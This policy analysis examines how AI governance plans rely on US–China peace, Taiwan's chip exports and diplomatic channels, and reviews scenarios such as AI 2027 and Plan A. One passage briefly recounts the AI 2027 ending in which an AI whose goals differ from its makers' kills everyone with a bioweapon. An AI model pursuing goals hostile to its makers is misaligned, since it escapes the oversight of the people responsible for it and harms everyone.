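# What AI plans assume about US–China relations and Taiwan, and how they fare if the assumption fails

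## Why plans for advanced AI depend on Taiwan and on US–China contact

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform human experts at almost all mental work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) reports that many experts expect them to succeed within a few years. An AI plan is a published proposal for how governments or companies should act so that the arrival of such systems goes well. The people who write these plans worry that a system will slip out of human control, that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, that great powers will go to war, or that a regime will use AI to make its rule permanent. They disagree about the remedy, but most of their plans require the United States and China to stay out of a major war, Taiwan to keep exporting the chips that AI runs on, and officials in Washington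 and Beijing to keep talking to each other. The writers seldom state these conditions.

### Three kinds of plan

Some plans rely on a lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. The leader uses that time to work on safety or to secure its position. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, describe the most ambitious version as a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. Company safety programmes also rely on a lead, though less explicitly, because only a company that is ahead of its rivals can pause to test a system without losing much.

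Other plans rely on an international agreement to limit or halt dangerous AI work. Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Barnett and Scher, who favour this route, want governments to build an "Off Switch" before it is needed. This is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development.

Deterrence by sabotage means threatening to disable a rival's AI projects to keep it from racing to build dominant AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

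Advocates of each approach argue partly by pointing to flaws in the others. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They also think China would respond if an American project worked towards a monopoly. Barnett and Scher doubt that threats of sabotage would stay stable for long, because they work only while each country can monitor and attack the other's projects. They rate the risk of war as high for both a national project and a standoff based on sabotage, but low for an agreed halt.

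Governments could also leave AI to private companies with little interference. Barnett and Scher say they have seen no credible account of how that situation could last, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject it as a national security strategy. This option is closer to a description of how things stand today than to a plan.

### Background premises

A plan can fail because of an unstated assumption. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to a method that began in military planning, gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The host thinks about the traffic, the weather and the bill, but takes for granted that the guest will love the seafood menu. If the guest is allergic to seafood, the evening fails even if everything else goes right.

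Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if events could overturn it. The worst surprises come from assumptions that are both, particularly when they are also unspoken. A background premise is a condition that a plan depends on without any argument that it will hold or any preparation for its failure. In the dinner example, the guest's taste for seafood is a background premise. Good weather need not be one, because a careful host checks the forecast and can move the dinner indoors.

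AI plans have many such conditions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an incomplete list of eight for Google's April 2025 safety plan, and the whole plan would fail if any one of them did. If each condition independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is about 43 per cent. The post recommends pairing a measure that depends on a condition with one that still works if that condition fails.

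Having several plans helps only if the fallback does not depend on the same condition as the plan it replaces. For example, someone might hope for an international agreement and keep deterrence by sabotage in reserve. If both plans need officials in Washington and Beijing to be able to reach each other, one diplomatic rupture would rule them both out.

Three background premises matter most for plans about advanced AI:

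- There is no major war between the United States and China.
- Nothing cuts off Taiwan's chip exports.
- Official channels between Washington and Beijing work.

The three premises are far from independent. A war over Taiwan would very likely end chip exports and ordinary diplomacy within days, so multiplying three separate probabilities, as in the example above, makes no sense. Because the premises tend to fail together, all three are more likely to hold than the multiplication suggests, which helps a plan that needs them all. But plans meant as insurance for one another are also more likely to fail at the same time.

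### Three test cases

Each premise has a test case in which it fails.

| Test case | What happens | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short blockade | China stops or chokes shipping and flights to Taiwan for up to about six months; the chip factories survive | Taiwan's chip exports |
| War over Taiwan | Fighting ends chip production on the island for years, with or without US forces taking part | No major war, and chip exports with it |
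| Breakdown of talks | Official US–China contact stops; there is no fighting and chips still ship | Working official channels |

A quarantine is a partial cordon short of a declared military blockade. Coast guard crews and customs inspectors enforce it, so it need not involve warships. If they hold up enough traffic for long enough, it affects chip supplies as a short blockade would. The definition of a blockade specifies that the factories survive, which matters because exports can then resume, and a plan has to get through a delay rather than a permanent loss.

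The war case includes a war that the United States stays out of. The premise of no US–China war would technically still hold, but plans that count on the chips would lose them all the same.

A breakdown of talks between the US and China is the mildest of the cases and the easiest to overlook. Nothing is destroyed and data centres keep receiving hardware, so the only question is how much of a plan depends on the two governments being able to talk.

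### How an AI chip comes about

Compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models, is among the most important inputs to AI progress. It comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers most of the steps in making these chips.

Engineers at American companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD first design the chip. Most chip designers don't own a factory that could build it.

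The blueprint then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. For nearly all leading AI chips, the fab belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs the most advanced fabs in the world. Its machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus onto discs of silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. This step produces the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

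Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, because the processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make most of this memory, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip. They ship the stacks to TSMC.

The next step is advanced packaging, a delicate process that joins processor and memory into one finished AI chip. TSMC uses a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which mounts several dies and memory stacks on a single base, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip components.

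Finally, manufacturers build the finished chips into servers and racks that a data centre can plug in. Taiwanese contract manufacturers do most of this work for Nvidia's products, according to Penchan, a personal investment site and not a strong source.

The design is mostly American and the memory mostly Korean, but the etching, the packaging and apparently much of the assembly happen in Taiwan, which makes the island the bottleneck. TSMC has fabs abroad, including in Arizona, but even American-made chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times opinion piece from spring 2026 that ran in The Straits Times. A blockade would therefore keep finished chips in Taiwan and keep out memory from Korea and dies from Arizona.

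ASML is also a bottleneck, perhaps as serious as Taiwan in industrial terms, but it is politically different because no neighbour claims the Netherlands, where the company is based.

A cut-off would stop the flow of new chips but leave installed compute, the AI chips already running in data centres at a given date, in place. It would also affect countries unevenly. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to another country, to restrict China's purchases of advanced AI chips generally. Huawei, China's best-known AI chip designer, lost access to TSMC and now builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

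A common argument that the chip premise is safe is that Taiwan's place in the chip trade gives it a "silicon shield". Many Taiwanese believe that China would not attack an industry on which its own economy depends. The Straits Times piece argues that American controls may have weakened the shield by pushing China to build its own supply chain, so that it would lose less by disrupting the one that serves the United States. The argument is plausible, but the piece does not estimate how much less.

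### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan lies roughly 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast and has about 23 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), the Qing Empire took the island in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895. Japan lost it in 1945 to the Republic of China, the state that then governed the mainland. In 1949 the Chinese Communist Party won the civil war and founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing. The defeated government retreated to Taiwan, where it remains and still calls itself the Republic of China. It lifted martial law in 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996.

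Taiwan governs itself in practice, with its own passports, a professional military and its own foreign policy (University of Washington, *Averting War Taiwan and US China Relations in 2026*, 2026). President Lai Ching-te says Taiwan is a sovereign country. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, wants lower tensions with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

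Beijing claims Taiwan but has never governed it. Its "one-China principle" holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is China's sole legal government. President Xi Jinping promises to strive for peaceful reunification but refuses to renounce force.

The US one-China policy sounds similar to Beijing's position but does not endorse its claim to Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) traces the policy through its founding documents. Since 1979, Washington has recognised the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China, but it only "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. In 1982 the Reagan administration also assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to take a position on its sovereignty, or to consult Beijing before selling arms to Taiwan.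 Relations with Taipei are unofficial, and a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, does much of the work of an embassy.

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to make defensive weapons available to Taiwan and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The act also makes it American policy to regard a boycott or embargo meant to settle Taiwan's future as a threat to peace in the region, which would include a blockade. But the act does not specify whether American forces would fight. This "strategic ambiguity" leaves open whether a war over Taiwan would be a war between the United States and China.

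### "Does not support" and "opposes"

The United States has long said that it "does not support" Taiwan independence, opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, supports dialogue across the Taiwan Strait, and expects the two sides to settle their differences peacefully and without coercion (Brookings, 2026).

Beijing wants Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence, not just that it "does not support" it. Washington already opposes unilateral changes, which would include a sudden declaration of independence by Taipei. But "does not support" leaves the United States without a view on where Taiwan should end up, while "opposes" would rule out independence however the parties reached it and put Washington on Beijing's side of the question. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) quotes Jennifer Welch, a former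 China and Taiwan director at the US National Security Council, as saying that the shift may look semantic but would have a meaningful impact. She expected China to use any such change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

Washington and Beijing both watch the wording of US policy on Taiwan closely. In May 2022 the State Department edited its fact sheet on Taiwan to remove the line saying the US "does not support" Taiwan independence, and put it back about a month later after Beijing protested. It dropped the line again in February 2025, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that American officials called the change a routine update.

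The pressure grew in 2026. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, President Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the policy had not changed and that the United States does not consult China on arms sales. At the White House in September, Xi publicly called on Trump for the first time to oppose Taiwanese independence. The American ambassador in Beijing said the next day that policy was unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

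Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to the Chinese account, Trump used the old wording, that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. The White House had not issued an account when Outlook India reported the Chinese one. Xi asked for cooperation on keeping advanced AI under human control, and in the same conversation warned the United States to avoid a major setback over Taiwan.

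Because of that pairing, the assumption of official contact also depends on Taiwan. A dispute over the island could end talks about AI even if shipping continued uninterrupted. Steps that support one assumption can also undermine the other. If Washington adopted Beijing's wording on Taiwan, or traded away an arms package, the talks might go better for a while, but Taiwan, with its fabs, would be easier to coerce.

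## What published plans say about war, Taiwan and diplomacy

Published AI plans discuss Taiwan and the risk of war between the United States and China, and some propose a treaty between the two governments. In the best-known scenario, AI creates the threat of a Taiwan crisis. Few plans consider in detail what would happen if a crisis over the island's political status came first, when the plan was only half carried out.

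A plan can leave out a Taiwan crisis, mention it as one of many troubles in the news, or treat it as a consequence of US–China rivalry over AI, with China moving against the island because it is losing the AI race. A plan helps policymakers most when it describes what to do differently if the crisis comes.

This section compares a selected sample of works that does not represent the whole literature. The sample consists of a proposal for a US government project, two long scenarios from one research group, and several forum posts. It leaves out influential documents such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the White House's AI Action Plan (2025), ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which may also discuss war, Taiwan and diplomacy.

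### A crisis that AI causes

Much of the debate starts from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast of how AI might develop, told as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, runs the research group AI Futures Project. Although *AI 2027* isn't a plan, its treatment of Taiwan matters because others use it when making plans.

In the scenario "AI 2027", a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. Some Communist Party members discuss closing the compute gap by force: "A blockade of Taiwan? A full invasion?" Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model, and they succeed in February 2027.

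In the AI 2027 scenario, the American president retaliates against China with cyberattacks on DeepCent, a fictional Chinese AI company, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. By August 2027 China's share of compute has fallen to 10 per cent, while US companies hold 70 per cent. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. The Pentagon draws up a plan for strikes on Chinese data centres.

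The motive for threatening Taiwan is always the AI race. The story's own summary of its two endings includes no blockade or invasion. In one ending, the Americans keep racing, and an AI whose goals differ from its makers' goals kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, they slow down, regain control of their AI and make a deal with China's weaker superintelligence.

A footnote mentions a Taiwan crisis without an AI motive. When AI rises to second place on the president's priority list, the footnote puts whatever crisis is under way in first place, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or a domestic upheaval. The crisis takes up the president's time but does not affect the chip supply.

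Diplomacy plays a larger part in the story but doesn't succeed until the end. In August 2027 American officials consider what an AI arms-control treaty might look like, using nuclear treaties as a starting point, but they would rather extend the American lead. China has more reason to want a treaty because it fears losing. Its approaches to US diplomats fail because Washington isn't interested, not because anyone cuts off contact over another issue.

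*AI 2027* concludes that the race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". The leading country would by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and its rivals would have to stop it by agreement, fight, or give in.

Barnett and Scher reason similarly when they compare the risk of war under different plans. Kokotajlo has since listed World War III among the five large problems that a race to superintelligence creates, because the balance of power would shift towards whichever nation reached it first (80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026).

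In these arguments, war is the result of bad AI policy, which suggests that a better policy would avoid it. That may be true of a war over AI, but a treaty on data centres would not settle who governs Taiwan, a dispute decades older than the AI race.

### A weak link in the supply chain

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a national effort to build superintelligence, notes that chip fabrication and packaging are "largely done in Taiwan". Its concern in that passage is tampering, since a project that relied on existing suppliers might install hidden Chinese trojan horses in some of the most sensitive data centres in America. The paper warns that moving the suppliers to the United States would take years, which the country may not have. It proposes going ahead with the project anyway, with mitigations that it acknowledges involve hard trade-offs.

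Inspecting hardware and isolating suspect machines can help protect a project from compromised chips, but neither helps if a blockade stops deliveries. Domestic factories would help with both problems, but according to the plan, they would come late. The plan clearly recognizes the dependence on Taiwan but treats it as a security problem, which does not in itself prepare a project for a cut-off.

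### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of its successor, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interests, including by trying to thwart America. The plan centres on a joint system of AI regulation that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Washington and Beijing take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit.

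Alexander considers the step about new chips easy, because the companies and factories involved, including TSMC in Taiwan, are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The US and Chinese governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would take part in the auditing.

The phrase is Alexander's, and he notes that the AI Futures Project has not endorsed his post, but his argument relies heavily on the phrase. If both powers audit the factories, Chinese inspectors will presumably work inside the most important buildings in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Taipei would have to accept them. The United States would direct Taiwan's leading company jointly with Beijing, although it has told Taiwan for decades that it won't even consult Beijing on arms sales. A deal that made this arrangement easy would already have changed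 Taiwan's position.

The commentator Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem. He also says each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. That worry would be especially strong in TSMC's factories, where the chipmaking knowledge is worth stealing.

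Plan A includes a detailed branch for what happens if the agreement collapses. Alexander thinks collapse is the largest danger of moving too slowly and gives two precedents. The START and New START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

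In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that compute would keep accumulating while a deal was in force. If the deal broke down and the race resumed, the countries would have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, so progress would be even faster than the progress they had agreed to avoid. Plan A therefore requires that each side be able to destroy any data centres the other builds after the signing. One method is a kill switch that the other side controls. Another is to build in third countries, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that an attack on them would kill nobody and would be less likely to start a world war.

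The Ukraine precedent applies closely to Taiwan. New START ran into trouble because of a war over a third territory, not because either side had developed a better missile. The kill switches would address one result of such a war, a renewed AI race, but they would not restore the supply of chips or the willingness to negotiate. They would also exist only once a deal was signed, so they would not help in a crisis during the years of bargaining beforehand.

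Plan A depends more on contact between officials than an ordinary arms treaty does. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when the two staffs stayed in constant touch and worked out the details as they went. Once a conventional treaty is signed, inspectors can do most of the checking, but an arrangement like the wartime one would suffer as soon as meetings stopped. But Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to have some effect even before China agrees, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress.

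### A war that comes first

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case against the forecasters. It argues that most AI forecasts assume any conflict with China would be largely about AI, but that there is a decent chance of one starting for other reasons before either government takes advanced AI seriously. The author claims no expertise on China and does not predict that a war is likely.

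The reasons are familiar and do not depend on AI. China is building up its military, including special barges for landing troops, and rehearsing landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces are sometimes said to want to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, their centenary year. Chinese leaders may see the next few years as an opportunity before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi was 72 when the author wrote, and may want to secure his legacy. The post also quotes prediction-market odds of an invasion, which the author thinks are slightly too high for the period to the end of 2027.

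The case for including a war also depends on when superhuman AI arrives. If it were certain to arrive in 2027, an unrelated war would have little time to come first, and a forecast could leave it out with little loss of accuracy. A later arrival leaves more years in which Xi or his successor might act. The post notes that at least some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. It criticises the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts for not mentioning a conflict. It also cites another scenario, in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034 and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI programme.

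Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this was a misleading lesson to take from his group's new model, and linked to a graph of how his and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast dates had changed. The claim rested on a run of the model with Lifland's median settings, in which AI that can automate coding arrives in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. The post's author apologised, amended the text to refer to "some of the forecasters", and added a footnote conceding that readers confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

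The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Another commenter calculated that the two men's forecasts implied at most a 27 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2028, and less than 40 per cent by January 2029. On those numbers, a war in 2027 or 2028 would probably come before the automated coder. Kokotajlo later put the median date for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, in the 2026 interview. That leaves less time for a war to come first, but it still means an even chance that full automation comes after 2028.

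The post also concedes that a model need not include every outside shock, and that someone extrapolating trends in compute and software need not also be a Taiwan expert. It argues only that forecasters should flag the omission and, if the risk is substantial, estimate it.

A made-up example shows why the flag matters. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance of some AI milestone by 2030 if there is no war. Suppose also that a war has a 20 per cent chance of coming first and would certainly delay the milestone past 2030. The overall chance by 2030 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The modeller's 50 per cent is still correct if there is no war, but anyone who reads it as the overall chance overestimates by ten points.

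This defence works better for a model than for a forecast that its makers call all-things-considered, since such a forecast should account for the chance of war. It works even less well for a plan, because officials will have to act whether or not there is a war, while a forecaster can limit a forecast to the case without one.

### What an early war would do to the plans

An early crisis might change the AI race without any fighting. A LessWrong post describes a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan or seizes some outlying islands to extract concessions. The United States might settle the dispute by loosening its export controls, or even by giving China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. A government that did not think AI decisive might see this as a minor concession that opens a new market for American companies. People who rely on export controls to keep China behind could therefore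 lose them in negotiations that weren't about AI. The scenario is speculative, but it is more plausible given that Trump has described an arms package for Taiwan as a negotiating chip.

A war could also convince leaders that AI matters, but at the worst possible time for them to learn it. The author expects that this would lead to attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects, and assassinations, with little room for safety research or cooperation. One possible benefit is that the two countries might sabotage each other enough to delay advanced AI by years. Nobody could choose that outcome as a policy, but it means that a war could either raise or lower AI risk, by an uncertain amount.

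A commenter applied the idea to the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where the Americans can slow down partly because Washington has a reserve: when it discovers that its AI is untrustworthy, it combines the leading American AI projects and gives OpenBrain more resources. The commenter expects that an invasion of Taiwan would lead the government to merge the companies early to make up for lost chips, so it would no longer have that reserve when it discovered the problem. If the two countries also had roughly equal compute by then, the commenter thinks neither would dare to stop. The alternative would be international coordination, which the commenter thinks an invasion would make far harder.

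That is one commenter's reasoning from a fictional story, but any plan that reserves resources for an emergency is at risk if a different emergency uses them first.

Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* discusses the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI will affect the balance of power between countries. The article accepts that the AI race bears on a possible conflict over Taiwan, but adds that events in the Taiwan Strait can also change the course of AI, because TSMC makes nearly all the chips that American AI companies want. Forecasts that consider only AI's effect on Taiwan are therefore incomplete.

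### Taiwan as a participant

*AI 2027* and Alexander's account of Plan A treat Taiwan mainly as a location for factories. Beijing debates whether to seize the island and Washington restrains it, while Taiwan's own government makes no important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong post considered this a common fault in discussions of a Taiwan war.

The commenter pointed out that Taiwan ran a secret nuclear programme until the late 1980s, when American pressure ended it, and that it now makes its own cruise missiles, some of which might reach strategic targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. A country able to run TSMC's factories could presumably build nuclear weapons if it had the uranium. So anyone who calls an invasion inevitable should say how Taiwan might respond.

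Other commenters doubted that these options would help much. One argued that trying to acquire nuclear weapons would make war very likely, and that a few primitive bombs would not win it. Most conventional missiles could not break a gravity dam, which holds back water by its own weight, at an acceptable cost. Another noted that nuclear deterrence needs either enough warning to launch before the enemy's missiles land or enough surviving weapons to strike back afterwards. Taiwan is small and close to the mainland, so it would struggle to have either. A third had more confidence in cheap drones, which are hard to jam and can destroy a tank for a fraction of its cost.

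Most of these commenters were not experts, and an anonymous thread can't settle the military question, but their complaint about the scenarios is fair. A Taiwanese government might refuse inspectors or provoke a crisis that both larger powers would rather avoid, and either act could upset a plan those powers had agreed on.

### Scenarios that include the war

A few writers have included the war in their scenarios. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a LessWrong post from around April 2025, keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. The post describes its scenario as semi-plausible but not the most likely future, and calls parts of it horrific. The title says "optimistic" because superhuman AI does not arrive this decade.

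The story begins with a global trade war and a depression, which wipe out many AI companies. By early 2026 the United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain gets by with hardware it can scavenge. China, which relies on older and smuggled chips, grows impatient and invades Taiwan in late 2026. The United States stays out because its politicians care less about Taiwan now that the country imports so little from it. The invasion is quick and mostly successful, but engineers at TSMC destroy their own factory before China can take it.

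Both powers then try to build the world's largest chip factory, which will take more than four years even on optimistic projections. In the United States, the president limits how many chips OpenBrain may use for itself, partly because of public anger at AI. China has no such limit and pools its resources to overtake the Americans. It ends up with a model slightly better than its best human researcher, but it speeds up research only threefold because thousands of copies think too much alike to replace thousands of different people. By late 2027 progress is very slow, and campaigners hope to persuade the two countries' leaders to sign a treaty that would slow the rebuilding of chip production.

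The post's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have not come true, though it was never meant as a prediction. It is more useful for showing what an early war would have to look like to help AI safety. The United States must stay out of the fighting, and both countries must lose access to Taiwan's chip factories and stay short of chips for years. US–China relations must also recover fast enough for a treaty to be conceivable about a year after China conquers Taiwan, a democracy the United States has armed for decades. Each assumption is possible, though the last is doubtful, and the hopeful ending needs all of them.

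The author explains that China had always planned the invasion in this story but moved it forward by a year or two because it was short of compute for AI. This mix of motives may be more realistic than a war purely about AI or purely about sovereignty, and neither the forecasters nor their critic spells it out.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum post, describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran. American commitments in Europe and the Middle East already pull resources away from Asia, and the post cites missile defences moved from South Korea to the Gulf. A long war over Iran might therefore give China an opening. In the worst case for Washington, Taiwan falls under Chinese control, economic warfare ends the American AI investment boom, and China's AI industry is the world's strongest by 2030 or earlier. The post also gives reasons why this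 might not happen. Greater American control of Middle Eastern oil would increase Washington's leverage over China, and the great powers might instead agree to divide the world into spheres of influence.

The post is unusual because its author's safety strategy does not depend on who wins. The author tries to solve safety problems in public so that AI developers anywhere can use the answers. This does not require an American lead, a treaty or a particular owner of TSMC. But developers need the time and freedom to apply what they read, and fewer would have them if governments took over AI projects in wartime and kept them secret.

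A commenter on that post asked Kokotajlo's team to release the rules of the tabletop exercise behind their scenario, or to redo the compute forecast for a case where the United States loses its Taiwanese supply. Either would be a small project compared with *AI 2040* and would help turn a vague worry into a scenario branch that planners could use.

The works differ most in what happens once a crisis arrives:

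| Work | Date | What it contains | Role of the crisis | What follows if it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | 2025 | Chip-making "largely done in Taiwan" | Taiwan is a security weakness; the supply-chain passage has no crisis | Move production home, which takes years |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | "A blockade of Taiwan? A full invasion?" | Consequence of AI rivalry, and once a backdrop | No branch; neither ending, as summarised, includes it |
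| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | 2026 | A joint US–China regime that covers TSMC's output | Taiwan is a backdrop; collapse of the deal is a planned-for branch | Rivals destroy data centres built since the deal |
| *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* | 2025 | China invades and the United States stays out | An old ambition that the AI race speeds up | AI progress stalls and a treaty becomes conceivable |
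| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | 2026 | War over Taiwan joins those over Ukraine and Iran | Mostly independent of AI | Safety researchers keep publishing for everyone |

The plans cover the three test cases unevenly. The two forum posts in the table deal with a war over Taiwan. A short blockade gets much less attention. Chinese officials discuss the idea in *AI 2027*, and the LessWrong post on war timelines treats it as a bargaining tactic. Neither account follows a plan through six months without new chips and the period afterward.

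The plans give the least attention to a breakdown of talks, perhaps because it lacks drama. In *AI 2027*, serious negotiations don't begin until the final bargain, and the failure branch in Plan A starts after the two governments have signed an agreement. None of these plans describes Beijing suspending contact over an arms sale to Taiwan when an AI agreement is half negotiated.

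## What forms a Taiwan crisis could take, and how likely each is

China already puts heavy pressure on Taiwan without landing troops. Analysts often rank its options by severity, from pressure drills through quarantine, blockade and missile strikes to invasion. China could skip steps or de-escalate, so the ranking doesn't predict the order of events.

### The escalation ladder

**Pressure drills.** The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sends ships and aircraft close to Taiwan and holds large exercises there, usually after something has angered Beijing. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a study of blockade scenarios, lists examples. China tested missiles off Taiwan after President Lee Teng-hui visited Cornell University in 1995. It fired missiles into the waters around the island when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in 2022. In October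 2024, days after President Lai's first National Day address, it held an exercise that included practice for a blockade.

Chinese drills stop little cargo, though a quarrel over one could interrupt official talks. They make more serious action easier by giving Chinese crews practice and getting Taiwan used to seeing them nearby. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks that frequent incursions make Taiwan less aware of real threats.

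In a **quarantine**, the China Coast Guard, the Maritime Safety Administration and a militia of civilian vessels would order ships bound for Taiwan to stop first at a Chinese port, and would board any that refused. Beijing would call this domestic law enforcement. Its pretext might be a political move by Taipei or an alleged breach of Chinese law. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested in a panel discussion (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025) that Beijing could allege a breach over the making or export of chips.

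Swift explained that a blockade is an act of war under international law and a quarantine is not. Another panellist, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, expected China to gain an early advantage while Washington worked out which of the two it was facing.

China might need to seize few ships to enforce a quarantine. Shipping experts told Cancian's team unanimously that commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to mariners. Insurance would be a further obstacle to shipping. In a war zone where 1 per cent of the traffic is lost, insuring a hull costs about 3 to 4 per cent of its value. The insurance market fails when losses reach a high single-digit percentage, well before the roughly 25 per cent loss rate at which cover would cost as much as the ship.

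Taiwan would then have to make concessions, send its navy against the Chinese coast guard or persuade the United States to step in. If Taiwan started sinking coast guard ships, Beijing would have to back down or escalate by sending its own navy.

In a **blockade**, the PLA itself would stop the traffic, at first perhaps with submarines and mines, which it could partly deny using, and later with open attacks on merchant ships and their escorts. China might start with a blockade or turn to one after a quarantine failed. Taiwan would feel the effects quickly. Its imports were worth 61 per cent of its GDP in 2022 and its exports 69 per cent, compared with 15 and 20 per cent for China, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*.

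A blockade would most likely escalate if American warships escorted merchant ships to Taiwan, because China would have to let them through or fire on them. If the two countries started fighting, a standard clause in shipping contracts would automatically cancel insurance in the area, because both are permanent members of the UN Security Council.

**Missile strikes.** China would have military reasons to hit the bases in Japan and Guam from which American aircraft would protect the convoys, and to hit Taiwan's power grid, which is easier to find than a submarine-hunting aircraft. Strikes on American bases would provoke strikes on the Chinese mainland. Chinese missile strikes could also begin an invasion, because a landing fleet needs control of the sea and air before it can cross safely.

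**Invasion.** Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer for East Asia whom Cancian quotes, thinks China will not attack while it believes it can still achieve unification without war. If it concludes that it cannot, he expects it to attack despite the consequences. On this view, the trigger is Beijing's political judgement of events in Taipei and Washington.

A blockade is a poor first step towards an invasion. It alerts other countries and uses up ships and weapons that the landing would need, so a Chinese leadership set on invading has reason to skip such intermediate steps. But the option of invading still affects how far China might escalate a blockade. Jacob Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, played on the Chinese side in one of the war games described below. His team felt freer to escalate a blockade when it thought it could invade if the blockade failed.

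A quarantine or blockade could produce the short blockade test case. Heavy missile strikes or a landing would probably bring about the war case.

### The war games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run two series of war games that explore how the more severe forms of a Taiwan crisis might unfold. In a war game, people play the roles of governments, and a set of rules determines what happens when their forces meet.

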